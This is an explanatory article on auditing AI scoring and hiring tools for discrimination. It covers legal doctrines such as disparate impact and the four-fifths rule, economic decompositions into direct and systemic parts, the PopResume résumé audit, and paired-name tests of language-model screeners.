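# Auditing AI systems for explicit, implicit and systemic discrimination

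## What explicit, implicit and systemic bias mean

Employers, lenders, courts and hospitals use AI systems to score people, rank them or recommend what to do with them. Such a system can treat people worse because of their race, sex, age or disability. Lawyers call these protected attributes because the law forbids discrimination based on them. An audit for discrimination is a structured examination that looks for this unequal treatment, measures it and, where possible, traces its cause. Different causes call for different tests and remedies, and much of the writing on the subject classifies them as explicit, implicit or systemic.

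A single hiring tool can have all three kinds of bias. Suppose a company uses a model to score applications for warehouse supervisor, and its recruiters interview the top-scoring 20% of applicants. The model's vendor trained it on ten years of the company's hiring decisions.

Explicit bias is different treatment by group that appears openly in a system's rules, inputs or statements. For example, a model might use the sex recorded on an application form to take four points off every application from a woman. An instruction telling a language model to prefer men would also be explicit bias, as would a written assessment that gave an applicant's sex as the reason for a low score.

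The vendor then deletes the box and trains the model again. Women's scores stay low because the model now marks down applicants who mention a women's football team or a women's college. These features are proxies, which carry information about the protected attribute without being the attribute itself. Implicit bias is different treatment of groups through proxies or unstated associations. *Explainability Methods to Detect and Measure Discrimination in Machine Learning Models* (Goethals, Martens and Calders, 2022) points out that deleting the attribute is a weak remedy, since any sufficiently rich data set is likely to contain proxies that correlate strongly with it.

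Systemic bias is a disparity between equally qualified people that arises because other decisions or institutions shaped the data a system uses. Suppose the vendor also removes the football teams and colleges, so that the model scores only years spent leading a shift. That experience does help to predict who will make a good supervisor, and two applicants with the same number of years get the same score. But local employers have long passed over capable women when choosing shift leaders, so a woman who would do the job as well as a man applies with fewer years of experience and scores lower. This can happen even if nobody at the company or the vendor has done anything that looks like discrimination.

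The reference qualification is the standard by which an auditor counts two people as "equally qualified", and the choice of standard can determine whether an audit finds systemic bias. If the standard is years of shift leadership, the man is better qualified and there is no disparity left to explain. If it is the ability to do the job, the disparity is real, and the auditor has to find a measure of ability that earlier employers did not distort. Economists have built a formal decomposition of disparities on this idea.

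Implicit and systemic bias are harder to separate than the example suggests. A reference to a women's football team is irrelevant to warehouse work, so a model can use it only as a sign of the applicant's sex. Shift leadership is relevant to the job but also correlates with sex. Most real features are like shift leadership, so a single gap in scores may reflect both kinds of bias.

### Different fields, different meanings

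Researchers who work on tabular models, which make predictions from rows and columns of data, define explicit and implicit bias by the model's inputs. Goethals and colleagues call bias explicit when the model directly uses the protected attribute, and implicit when a neutral attribute substantially disadvantages the protected group. Their method, PreCoF, uses counterfactual explanations to tell the two apart. For each person who received a bad decision, it searches for the smallest change to that person's record that would have reversed the decision. If changing the protected attribute alone is enough, the bias is explicit. To look for implicit bias, the researchers remove the protected attribute, retrain the model and compare which other attributes most often explain bad decisions in each group.

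The researchers tested this on a model that predicted reoffending from records of juvenile offenders in Catalonia. Among foreigners predicted to reoffend, 25% would have received the opposite prediction if their records had listed them as local. No local would have received a better prediction if listed as a foreigner. After the researchers removed foreign status and retrained the model, national group, an obvious proxy for foreign status, appeared more often in the explanations for foreigners than in those for locals.

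*Systemic* has no settled meaning in this vocabulary. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview of methods of this type, describes the test for implicit bias as uncovering "systemic biases". But the test examines only a model and its data columns. It can show that national group is a proxy for foreign status, but not whether policing, schooling or earlier court decisions caused the records of foreigners and locals to differ.

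Research on language models took the terms "explicit bias" and "implicit bias" from psychology. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) defines explicit bias in people as attitudes that a person consciously holds and can report, and implicit bias as automatic associations between a social group and other concepts. Psychologists usually measure implicit bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times people as they sort words. If someone sorts faster when "flower" shares a key with "pleasant" than when it shares one with "unpleasant", they presumably associate flowers with pleasantness. People who profess egalitarian views often show biased associations on this test, and the correlation between measures of explicit and implicit bias is consistently weak.

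Researchers call a language model's bias explicit if the model states it when they ask directly, and implicit if it emerges from a task that does not mention prejudice. In one such task, the model receives a shuffled list of words about careers and families and has to assign either "Ben" or "Julia" to each. The distinction is based on the model's behaviour because a model has no reaction times of the kind used to measure implicit bias in people and, so far as anyone can show, no attitudes to report.

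Researchers dispute how much these results mean, partly because they dispute what the human test measures. Psychologists long interpreted it as a measure of hidden personal attitudes. Apsel and Jones describe growing support for another view, that implicit associations reflect statistical regularities in a person's surroundings, such as which words occur together. That view fits language models rather well, since they learn from such regularities. It also brings implicit bias close to systemic bias, because the associations would then result from how society has treated people. Birhane (2026), in *Algorithmic Bias*, is more doubtful about applying human tests to algorithms and warns that doing so uncritically can mislead. The warning seems fair for any claim about what a model "really believes", but it has less force against the narrower claim that a model pairs the name Julia with family.

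The same result can have opposite labels under the two usages. For example, a language model may answer, when asked, that it has no preference between men and women, but give an application a lower score once someone adds the line "Sex: female". This is explicit bias by the tabular definition, since the model uses the attribute, but implicit bias by the psychological definition, since its answer contradicts this preference.

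An auditor who changes "Ben" to "Julia" on an application, leaves everything else alone and sees the score fall by four points has found a direct effect. This is the change in a system's output when only the signal of group identity changes. The test doesn't show which of several mechanisms caused the fall. The vendor may have written an instruction to favour men. The model may have learned an association between men and supervision that appears nowhere in its instructions or its answers. Or the model may be responding to something besides sex that the name suggests, such as age, class or first language. Separating these explanations takes further evidence, such as the text of the instructions or a repetition of the test with many different names.

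### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers in the United States distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes disparate treatment as a decision that treats someone less favourably than similar people because of a protected attribute. It describes disparate impact as a policy that appears neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group. European lawyers speak of direct and indirect discrimination. An employer in Europe can justify indirect discrimination by passing a proportionality test, which, according to Goethals and colleagues, means showing that the attribute is both legally necessary and proportionate.

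The American doctrine of disparate impact goes back to *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 Supreme Court case. The company required a high school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination. The Supreme Court still held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal employment discrimination law, because Congress had aimed the Act at the consequences of employment practices, not simply at their motivation.

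Congress wrote the disparate impact doctrine into Title VII in 1991, and a case now proceeds in three steps. The plaintiff has to show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can answer that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative that would do less harm. The requirement to identify a particular practice matters for AI because a scoring model is often one of several stages, and a lopsided workforce is not enough to identify which stage caused the imbalance.

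These legal terms do not match the technical ones. Disparate treatment depends on the reason for a decision, so it includes an employer deliberately picking a neutral-looking criterion to keep a group out. A researcher on tabular models would call the same bias implicit. Disparate impact includes a model's use of meaningless proxies and can also include systemic bias, which other fields treat separately. *Griggs* is easiest to understand as a case of systemic bias, because a power company's diploma requirement carried the results of unequal schooling into its hiring.

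The reach of disparate-impact doctrine is now disputed. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, accepts that Title VII contains disparate-impact liability but treats it as a way to expose hidden intent. On this reading, an employer is liable only where the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination, and needs to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Its main argument is that if unequal results alone can make an employer liable, the employer has a reason to adjust decisions by race, which is itself unlawful. The opinion's chief example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which New Haven threw out the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates had done better on it.

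The incentive is real, but the narrow reading fits poorly with *Griggs*, where the Court said explicitly that good intentions do not excuse a practice with discriminatory effects. If courts adopted that reading, American employment law would no longer cover most systemic bias, since a criterion like years of shift leadership is rational and implies no intent. So far they have not had to follow it, because the opinion advises federal agencies and does not change the statute. But enforcement has already shifted, and the Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*.

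Economists also divide discrimination into direct and systemic parts. Total discrimination is the whole disparity between groups among people who are equally qualified by a stated standard. The direct part occurs because group identity itself changes the decision. The rest is systemic and reaches the decision through other characteristics.

| Field | Open or direct bias | Bias through proxies or associations | Effects of other institutions |
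|---|---|---|---|
| Tabular models | Explicit: the model uses the protected attribute | Implicit: the model uses proxies | No settled term |
| Language models | Explicit: the model avows the bias | Implicit: associations or behaviour reveal the bias | A source of the associations |
| US law | Disparate treatment: the attribute is the reason for the decision | Disparate impact, or disparate treatment if someone chose the proxy on purpose | Disparate impact, if the practice lacks sufficient justification |
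| European law | Direct discrimination | Usually indirect discrimination, unless justified | Indirect discrimination, unless justified |
| Economics | Direct discrimination: group identity changes the decision | Direct if the signal of identity triggers it, otherwise systemic | Systemic discrimination |

### Older classifications by origin

In 1996, before machine learning was widespread, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a way to classify bias in computer systems that researchers still cite. They called a system biased only if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly, which excludes random errors and systematic errors that treat nobody unfairly. They sorted bias by its source. In Birhane's summary, preexisting bias comes from social institutions and practices, technical bias comes from technical constraints, and emergent bias arises in the context of use. The warehouse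 model would have emergent bias if the company started using it for office jobs, where shift leadership has little relevance.

Schwartz and colleagues, writing for NIST, also distinguish three kinds of bias: systemic, statistical and human. They attribute systemic bias to institutional procedures that favour some groups over others. It needs no conscious prejudice, only a majority that follows the existing rules. Statistical bias comes from errors such as an unrepresentative sample. For example, a model may judge women's applications badly simply because it has seen few of them. Human bias consists of systematic errors in thought and includes implicit bias. In NIST's scheme, implicit bias is therefore a bias of the people who build a system, use it or interpret its output.

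Both schemes classify a bias by its origin, whereas *explicit* and *implicit* describe how it operates once it is in the system. The same preexisting prejudice can therefore enter the warehouse model explicitly, as a rule about sex, or implicitly, as a penalty on women's football teams. An auditor who finds the rule still doesn't know who put it there or why.

### Audits, access and the impact ratio

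Birhane traces the current wave of AI audits to two investigations. In 2016, journalists at ProPublica examined a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending and reported bias against racial minorities. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial facial recognition products and found that performance differed by gender and skin tone. Auditing has since become its own field, but it has no agreed definition of fairness, so auditors have to choose what to measure and defend that choice.

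What an auditor can find out depends first on access. With access to outputs alone, the auditor can submit cases and read the results. This is enough for a paired test, in which the auditor submits two cases that are identical except for the signal of group identity. To learn who actually applied and what happened to them, the auditor needs records of real decisions. These records allow an outcome audit, which compares a deployed system's decisions or errors across groups, provided that the auditor knows or can estimate each person's group. With access to model internals, meaning the scoring function, the learned weights and perhaps the training data, the auditor can trace how the model produced a score or retrain it without a suspect feature. The PreCoF test for implicit bias requires access to internals because it involves retraining.

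Auditors often have only partial access to a system. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, writes that auditors in hiring and credit typically have the input features, the protected attributes and the final ranking, but not the function that produced it. Goethals and colleagues note that different explanation methods often disagree about the same model, so an owner who controls the audit can pick the explanation that hides the bias. They want independent auditors to look for patterns of bias, and courts to decide whether an employer can justify them.

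The commonest measurement in an audit of hiring is also the simplest. A group's selection rate is the share of its members who receive the favourable decision, and its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. If the warehouse company interviews 60 of 200 men and 21 of 100 women, the selection rates are 30% and 21%, and the women's impact ratio is

0.21 ÷ 0.30 = 0.70.

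Under the four-fifths rule, federal enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so this result would count against the company. New York City's audit law for hiring tools also uses impact ratios.

The rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978. One of them was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The rule has never had the force of a statute, because Title VII lets the EEOC issue binding regulations only on procedure, recordkeeping and reporting. The EEOC now intends to withdraw its interpretive guidelines. National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) lists a final rule projected for November 2026, to take effect in January 2027. Title VII would stay in force and private plaintiffs could still sue, but employers would lose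 the accepted method of proving that a test is related to the job.

The ratio is a crude measurement, whatever its legal standing. Ferrara objects to comparing a single figure with a fixed threshold because the figure is unstable in small groups. Suppose the company interviews 30% of men and only ten women apply. Interviewing two women gives a ratio of 0.67 and interviewing three gives a ratio of 1, so the result for one applicant determines whether the tool passes. In large groups, a tool can pass despite a real disparity. With 10,000 applicants of each sex, 3,000 interviews for men and 2,500 for women give a ratio of 0.83, which clears the threshold, though chance would almost never produce a gap that large. Courts have used tests of statistical significance for this reason, but Schwartz and colleagues report that federal appeals courts disagree on whether a plaintiff must also show that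 the difference is large enough to matter in practice.

A ratio of 0.70 also does not identify the kind of bias. The deduction of four points, the dislike of women's football teams and the reliance on shift leadership could each have produced it. A ratio of 1 does not prove equal treatment either, because a model can favour women on one feature and penalise them on another so that, as Ferrara notes, the two effects cancel out. The ratio is even less suited to detecting disability discrimination. Under American law, this depends on whether a test screens out a particular person because of a disability, or whether the employer has refused that person a reasonable accommodation. Schwartz and colleagues warn that an employer can equalise the rates of whole groups and still discriminate in either way.

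## Theory: dividing a disparity into direct and systemic parts

Economists have mostly studied one source of disparity, the effect of group identity itself. They ask whether an employer would have treated the same application differently if it had come from someone of another race or sex. That comparison doesn't capture any disadvantage already present in the application. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025, *Quarterly Journal of Economics*) measures a broader quantity, total discrimination, and divides it into direct and systemic parts.

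A recruiter sees an applicant's group identity and the rest of the application, such as schooling, previous jobs and letters of recommendation. Economists call everything the recruiter sees other than group identity the signal. The direct part of a disparity is the difference in decisions between people with the same signal but different group identities. The systemic part is the disparity that would remain if the recruiter applied the rule they use for one group to everybody. It arises because people with the same reference qualification can have different signals.

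### A worked example

Suppose that all the applicants for a job, from groups A and B, are equally able to do it. A screening tool looks only at whether an applicant has an unbroken work history. It passes 60% of those who do and 30% of those who don't. In group A 80% have an unbroken history, and in group B 50% do. The pass rates are:

Group A: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 30% = 54%

Group B: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 30% = 45%

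The tool makes no use of group identity, yet the gap is nine points, all of it systemic. Now suppose the vendor adds a rule that lowers group B's pass rate by four points, whatever the applicant's history. Group B's rate falls to 41% and the gap grows to 13 points, which divide as follows:

54 − 41 = (54 − 45) + (45 − 41)

13 total = 9 systemic + 4 direct

The 45% figure is the rate at which group B would pass, with its actual work histories, if the tool treated it like group A. An auditor with records of the tool's decisions can calculate it by applying group A's pass rate for each kind of history to group B's mix of histories. In real hiring, the auditor rarely knows which applicants are equally able. Bohren and colleagues designed an experiment, the iterated audit, to measure both the direct and systemic parts by linking paired tests at successive decisions.

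With the penalty in place, the impact ratio is 41 ÷ 54 = 0.76, and the tool fails the four-fifths rule. If the vendor removes the penalty, the ratio rises to 45 ÷ 54 = 0.83 and the tool passes, though nine points of the original 13-point gap remain. If the vendor instead kept the penalty but made the tool rely less on work history, passing 50% of unbroken histories and 40% of the others, group A's rate would be 48% and group B's 41%. The ratio would be 0.85, and the tool would pass with an open penalty on group B still in its code.

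In its June opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel also calls the guidelines containing this rule an unconstitutional reading of Title VII. The law firm Crowell & Moring expects litigants to use the opinion's arguments (*DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

The division into parts is not always unique. Suppose the vendor's penalty applies only to members of group B with an unbroken history and lowers their pass rate by eight points. Half of group B has an unbroken history, so the group's overall rate falls by four points, again to 41%. Averaged over group B's histories, the direct part is four points and the systemic part nine, as before. But 80% of group A have unbroken histories, so the same penalty averaged over group A's histories is 6.4 points, which leaves 6.6 for the systemic part. Both calculations are correct, and Bohren, Hull and Imas (2024), in an earlier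 version of the article, give both. They also suggest averaging the two, which here would give 5.2 points direct and 7.8 systemic. Anyone who reports the "direct" share of a disparity therefore has to specify the weighting, since the share here is 31% with group B's histories and 49% with group A's.

### Choosing who counts as equally qualified

The example used ability to do the job as the reference qualification. If an auditor examined the same tool and applicants but used work history instead, they would compare applicants with the same history, find only the four-point penalty and report no systemic discrimination.

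Bohren and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary dispute among three economists. A nurse writes up each patient's medical history, and a physician reads the file, talks to the patient and decides whether to recommend screening for colorectal cancer. The first economist gives Black and white patients identical files and scripts. She finds that the physician recommends screening slightly less often for white patients, and concludes that they face some discrimination. The second has the patients tell the nurse identical histories. Nurses describe the white patients' histories in more serious language, and white patients end up with slightly more recommendations. The third tests a representative sample of patients for cancer and finds that, among those with the same result, white patients are much more likely than Black patients to get a recommendation. Black patients less often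 know whether their parents or grandparents had the disease, because their families have had less contact with doctors.

All three measured something real, but they disagree because each chose a different reference qualification: the physician's file, the history the patient gave the nurse, or the disease itself. That choice determines what can count as a source of discrimination. If the reference is the file, only the physician's decision counts. If it is the history the patient gave, the nurse's decision counts too. If it is whether the patient has cancer, everything that affected what the patient knew also counts.

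If an auditor uses the full signal as the standard, total discrimination equals direct discrimination. If the auditor instead treats everybody as equally qualified, the whole raw gap between the groups counts as discrimination. Productivity in the job itself is a standard between these extremes, and Bohren and colleagues consider it closest to the legal idea of disparate impact because it allows for business necessity.

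The choice depends on which earlier disadvantages a decision-maker should have to answer for, and data can't settle that. An article from Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, describes one such dispute over studies of lending. The researchers had compared borrowers with similar credit scores and leverage, which is standard practice in economics. The journalist Michael Hobbes ridiculed this as removing the influence of every other racist system and then finding no racism. His complaint is fair if the studies are meant to describe the whole disadvantage of Black borrowers, but weaker if they are meant to establish whether loan officers treated similar files differently, which is also worth knowing.

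Economists call a control variable "bad" when discrimination has already affected it. In their 2022 working paper, Bohren, Hull and Imas use *Griggs* as an example. Duke Power treated Black and white employees alike if they had the same schooling, so a study that controlled for schooling would have missed the disparity among people equally able to do the job.

Preferences are harder to classify. A woman may choose a job with flexible hours, or avoid asking for a raise, and later have a weaker record as a result. The later disparity counts as discrimination if the auditor's standard goes back to a time before upbringing shaped her preferences, but not if the standard includes those preferences. Bohren and colleagues treat this as an open debate, and their framework accommodates either answer. That is reasonable for a measurement tool, but it means that whether an audit finds "discrimination"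 depends partly on a decision made before anyone looked at the data.

A broad standard also makes it harder to assign responsibility. The textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) discusses the objection that studies of single decisions neglect laws, infrastructure and education, and focus attention on fixing algorithms. For example, a court might do more good by providing transport and child care than by predicting which defendants will miss a hearing and punishing them. The textbook still defends studying single decisions, partly because people can bring a claim against a particular firm or institution and demand a change it can make.

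An auditor can use more than one standard. Bohren and colleagues point out that estimates with more and fewer controls measure different things, and that the difference between them can measure systemic discrimination. In the worked example, total discrimination is four points among applicants with the same work history and 13 among applicants with the same ability. The nine-point difference comes from work histories.

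### Where the systemic part comes from

Bohren and colleagues distinguish informational from technological sources of systemic discrimination. A source is informational if equally productive people have different signals, and technological if earlier decisions have changed how productive people are. "Technological" here refers to the production of skill, not to computers.

One informational source is signal inflation, in which one group's signals are better on average than those of equally productive people in another group. Black defendants are less likely to have a clean criminal record than white defendants with the same risk of misconduct before trial. Police can cause this difference by stopping and charging Black people more often. A bail judge who knew about it could correct for it by giving less weight to a Black defendant's record, but that would be direct discrimination against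 white defendants. In the worked example, a tool without the penalty could close the gap by adding nine points to group B's pass rate. A paired test would then find a nine-point direct effect against group A. In the Office of Legal Counsel's view, disparate-impact liability encourages this kind of adjustment.

The other informational source is differential screening, in which the signal is less accurate for one group. The Becker Friedman Institute, a research centre at the University of Chicago, gives the example of a medical trial that excludes women, which leaves doctors with diagnostic procedures that work best for men. An employer can have the same problem with a test developed on male workers. Adjusting the pass mark doesn't help, because it adds no information about women. The employer has to collect better information about women or ignore the extra precision it has about men. Random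 error in a test pushes some strong applicants below the pass mark and lifts some weak ones above it, and this test has more of that error for women. An employer could therefore pass equal shares of men and women, with an impact ratio of 1, while rejecting a much larger share of capable women than of capable men.

Technological sources include worse schools and less training at work. Expecting discrimination can also leave workers less skilled. Bohren and colleagues cite a 1993 model by the economists Stephen Coate and Glenn Loury in which workers who expect discrimination in hiring have less reason to invest in skills. Employers then see less skilled applicants from the group, which confirms their low opinion of it. An auditor who uses current productivity as the reference qualification excludes these sources by definition, because workers made less productive by poor training count as less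 qualified. To include them, the auditor has to compare people who were equally productive at an earlier point, such as when they entered the labour market.

Two groups can receive different signals and still be selected at the same rate. In the cancer example, suppose nurses rate 30% of Black patients as medium risk and 20% as high risk, and rate 20% of equally qualified white patients as medium risk and 30% as high risk. A physician who screens everyone rated medium or above screens half of each group, but one who screens only high-risk patients screens 20% of the Black patients and 30% of the white patients. The same biased ratings cause a screening disparity only under the higher cut-off, so the owner of a scoring tool can create or remove systemic discrimination just by moving the cut-off.

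### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Deleting the protected attribute removes a penalty written into the code, as in the worked example. But if a model learned the penalty from past decisions and the data still contain proxies for the attribute, some of the penalty remains. A small calculation shows how much can remain.

Suppose past recruiters took four points off the score of every applicant from group B, and a vendor trains a model to reproduce their scores. If the data include a column for group, the model learns to deduct the same four points. The vendor therefore deletes the column but keeps the applicants' addresses. The groups are equal in size, and 90% of group B live north of the river, compared with 10% of group A. Address is otherwise unrelated to the scores.

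Nine in ten northern applicants belong to group B, so the average deduction among northerners in the training data is 3.6 points. Among southerners it is 0.4 points. A model that minimises its average squared error will learn these deductions, because they give the best available prediction of what the recruiters did. Group B then loses an average of

0.9 × 3.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 3.28 points,

and group A loses 0.72. The gap is 2.56 points, or 64% of the original penalty. The rest has not simply disappeared, either. Members of group A who live in the north now lose 3.6 points each, though the recruiters never penalised them.

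A second proxy would make the address more informative. If a model also has first names, colleges and former employers, it can often predict the recruiters' deduction almost as accurately as it could with the group column, and the gap grows back towards four points.

Deleting the column also changes how an economist classifies the disparity. Applicants with the same address and history now get the same score whatever their group, so the direct part is zero and the 2.56 points count as systemic. Bohren and colleagues accept this. Their definition of systemic discrimination covers rules that use other information as a stand-in for group, and they mention redlining, in which American mortgage lenders favoured borrowers from mostly white neighbourhoods over equally creditworthy borrowers from mostly Black ones.

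Rules that ignore group identity can also benefit a disadvantaged group. Texas guarantees a place at its state-funded universities to every student who graduates in the top tenth of a Texas high school class. Barocas and colleagues point out that this rule would do little to increase racial diversity if the high schools were not segregated. Race is not a criterion in the rule, but the rule's effect depends on where families of different races live.

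Calling all of this systemic is a problem for an auditor because the category then includes both a preference for unbroken work histories, which an employer could perhaps defend in court, and a penalty on northern addresses, which would be much harder to defend.

### Splitting the indirect effect: PopResume

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to separate the two. They built a set of artificial résumés for auditing AI résumé screeners and used the methods of causal inference, which compare what happens with what would have happened if one thing had been different. If the protected attribute is sex, they define three quantities, each an average over many applicants:

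Total effect = score of a man with a man's résumé − score of a woman with a woman's résumé

Direct effect = score of a man with a woman's résumé − score of a woman with a woman's résumé

Indirect effect = score of a man with a man's résumé − score of a man with a woman's résumé

Here "a woman's résumé" means the education, experience, name and address that the applicant would have as a woman. The direct and indirect effects add up to the total effect. In the worked example, changing from group B to group A has a direct effect of 4 points and an indirect effect of 9, for a total of 13, the same figures as in the economists' decomposition. The formulas are meaningful only if it makes sense to change one attribute of a person and hold the rest fixed, which is disputed, especially for race.

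The researchers then split the indirect effect into a part that passes through job qualifications and a part that passes through demographic proxies. They define qualifications as education and years of experience, and proxies as the applicant's name and home state. They associate the first part with the legal defence of business necessity and the second with redlining. Since qualifications and proxies can influence each other, the result depends on which the researchers change first, so they calculate it both ways and take the average, as Bohren and colleagues suggest for their own decomposition.

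This calculation requires résumés in which sex, race, education, experience and place are correlated as they are in the population. Most tests of AI screeners instead insert a demographic signal into a fixed résumé, which breaks those correlations. Yu and colleagues took employed people aged 18 to 44 in five common occupations from a large US census survey, keeping their actual sex, race, age, state and education. They estimated years of experience from a long-running household survey, drew first names from Social Security records according to sex and age, and drew surnames from census counts according to race. They then used fixed rules to turn the profiles into 60,884 résumés.

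Four language models scored the résumés as text, from 0 to 100 for suitability. Four vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, scored pictures of the résumés, with and without a computer-generated photograph of the applicant. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was in both sets, so there were seven distinct models, all released between 2023 and 2025. There were 120 tests, covering five occupations, three formats and two protected attributes (sex and race), with four models for each combination. Yu and colleagues describe five patterns in the results.

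| Pattern | Effects that differed detectably from zero | Number of tests |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discrimination without a stated attribute | Direct effect, though the résumé did not state sex or race | 49 of 80 |
| Cancellation | Direct and indirect effects in opposite directions, with no detectable total | 6 of 120 |
| Qualifications only | Indirect effect through education and experience | 6 of 120 |
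| Proxies only | Indirect effect through name and state | 6 of 120 |
| Mixed | Indirect effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 |

The patterns can overlap because a screener in the mixed category may also have a direct effect. The counts show how often an effect was statistically detectable, not how large it was. With thousands of résumés for each occupation, even a small effect can be detectable.

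Cancellation occurred in only six cases, but they confirm that a problem Ferrara raised about impact ratios occurs in real models. An outcome audit of those screeners would have found no disparity. The mixed pattern is much more common and is the best argument for splitting the indirect effect. In 53 tests, an auditor with a single figure for the indirect effect could not have told how much of it came from experience and how much from a name.

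The most common finding, a direct effect, is odd when a résumé does not state the applicant's sex, because a model can then only infer it from something else on the page. Yu and colleagues explain the direct effect as such an inference, likely from names and education. But by their own definitions, an influence that passes through the name belongs to the proxy part of the indirect effect. The estimation method may explain this discrepancy. To keep the estimates stable, the researchers pooled the values of variables that had many categories. If they pooled first names, two names in the same pool could still suggest different sexes to the model, and the resulting difference in scores would count as a direct effect of sex. The 49 tests are good evidence that leaving sex and race off a résumé does not stop a model from responding to them, but weaker evidence about whether the effect is direct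 or passes through proxies.

Adding a photograph noticeably increased the direct effect in 8 of 20 comparisons. The generated faces may also have differed in hairstyle or glasses, which the researchers did not control.

No one yet knows how accurately the method recovers a bias of known size. Yu and colleagues propose testing this by building models with a deliberate bias along one path, such as a penalty on certain names, and checking whether the estimates match that bias. Until someone does this, the exact division of a disparity between paths deserves less confidence than the finding that several paths are usually active at once.

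### Education as a qualification and as a result of discrimination

Even perfect estimates would not settle whether education should count as a legitimate qualification. Duke Power's diploma requirement is an awkward case for PopResume. A screener that applied it would not use names or addresses and would produce a disparity entirely through education. Yu and colleagues describe this "qualifications only" pattern as potentially defensible, yet the Supreme Court held the requirement unlawful.

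The worked example has the same difficulty. An auditor who followed PopResume would attribute the nine points that pass through work history to job qualifications. An auditor who followed Bohren and colleagues, with ability as the reference qualification, would agree on every number but count those nine points as discrimination, because the applicants are equally able and their work histories add nothing the employer needs to know.

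The underlying problem is that business necessity depends on whether a particular qualification predicts performance in a particular job and how much weight it deserves, not on the type of information. A degree may be essential for one occupation and irrelevant to another. Even when a degree is relevant, a model can give it far too much weight. PopResume has no measure of job performance, so it cannot be used to test either point. Its sample also includes only people who already work, so it leaves out anyone whom earlier discrimination kept out of employment.

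Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their grouping is a normative choice, that it may differ between countries and industries, and that auditors can use another. An auditor who is unsure whether education is a qualification or a proxy could run the calculation both ways and report how much of the disparity changes category. If most of it does, the employer's defence depends on whether the degree is necessary for the job, and the relevant evidence is how well people with and without it perform in that job.

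## Paired tests: changing only the identity of the applicant

In PopResume, education, experience and place differ between groups as they do in the population. A paired test holds them fixed, so it measures only the direct effect of identity. The auditor does not need to know who would be good at the job, because the two applicants in a pair have the same record.

### From car dealerships to language models

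According to *Testing discrimination in practice*, a chapter of the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development pioneered paired testing in the 1970s to study how minority home buyers and renters fared. In a later study, Ian Ayres and Peter Siegelman sent 38 testers in pairs to about 150 car dealerships to bargain for the same model of car. The testers were close in age and education, wore similar clothes and followed a script. Black men received final offers about $1,100 higher than white men did.

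Written applications are easier to match than people. In 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan published an experiment in which they answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés under names such as Emily and Greg, or Lakisha and Jamal. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50% more callbacks, an advantage equivalent to eight extra years of experience. The gap was only about 3.2 percentage points because callbacks were rare, and about 6.5% of résumés with Black-sounding names received one.

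Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent more than 83,000 applications to jobs at 108 companies. A distinctively Black name lowered an applicant's chance of being contacted by 2.1 percentage points. The fifth of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies that discriminated against Black applicants. Men and women were contacted about equally often on average, but an average gap near zero can hide discrimination in both directions. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, notes that some companies favoured women and others men.

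To test a language model, an auditor writes a candidate profile and matches it with a job posting. The auditor then copies the profile and replaces the name with one distinctive of another group. The auditor sends each version to the model in a separate request, with the same instructions, and records both answers. After repeating this with many postings and names, the auditor counts the pairs in which the answers differ. The two versions can be identical except for the name because a model that handles each request separately cannot detect the duplicate, whereas an employer who received the same résumé under two names would notice.

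### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) is the largest test of this kind, covering 14 models from eight developers. The researchers took about 6,000 real postings for entry-level jobs in the United States, chosen to resemble the firms in the experiment by Kline and colleagues. They made four pairs of profiles for each posting, or 24,024 pairs in total. They instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone screen.

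GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, said yes only to the white-coded name in 953 pairs and only to the Black-coded name in 443. In the other 22,628 pairs it gave both names the same answer. The gap is

(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12%,

or 2.12 percentage points in favour of white-coded names.

Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test to check whether chance could have produced this gap. The test ignores the pairs with matching answers, since they contain no information about which name the model favours. If the name had no influence, each remaining pair would be equally likely to split either way, like the toss of a coin. With *b* pairs split one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

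χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c) = (510 − 1)² ÷ 1,396 = 185.6.

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, so it is not a plausible explanation here. For GPT-5.4-mini, the split was 871 to 904 and the statistic was 0.58, well within the range of chance. The four pairs for each posting are not independent, so the researchers repeated the analysis by resampling whole postings, and their conclusions did not change.

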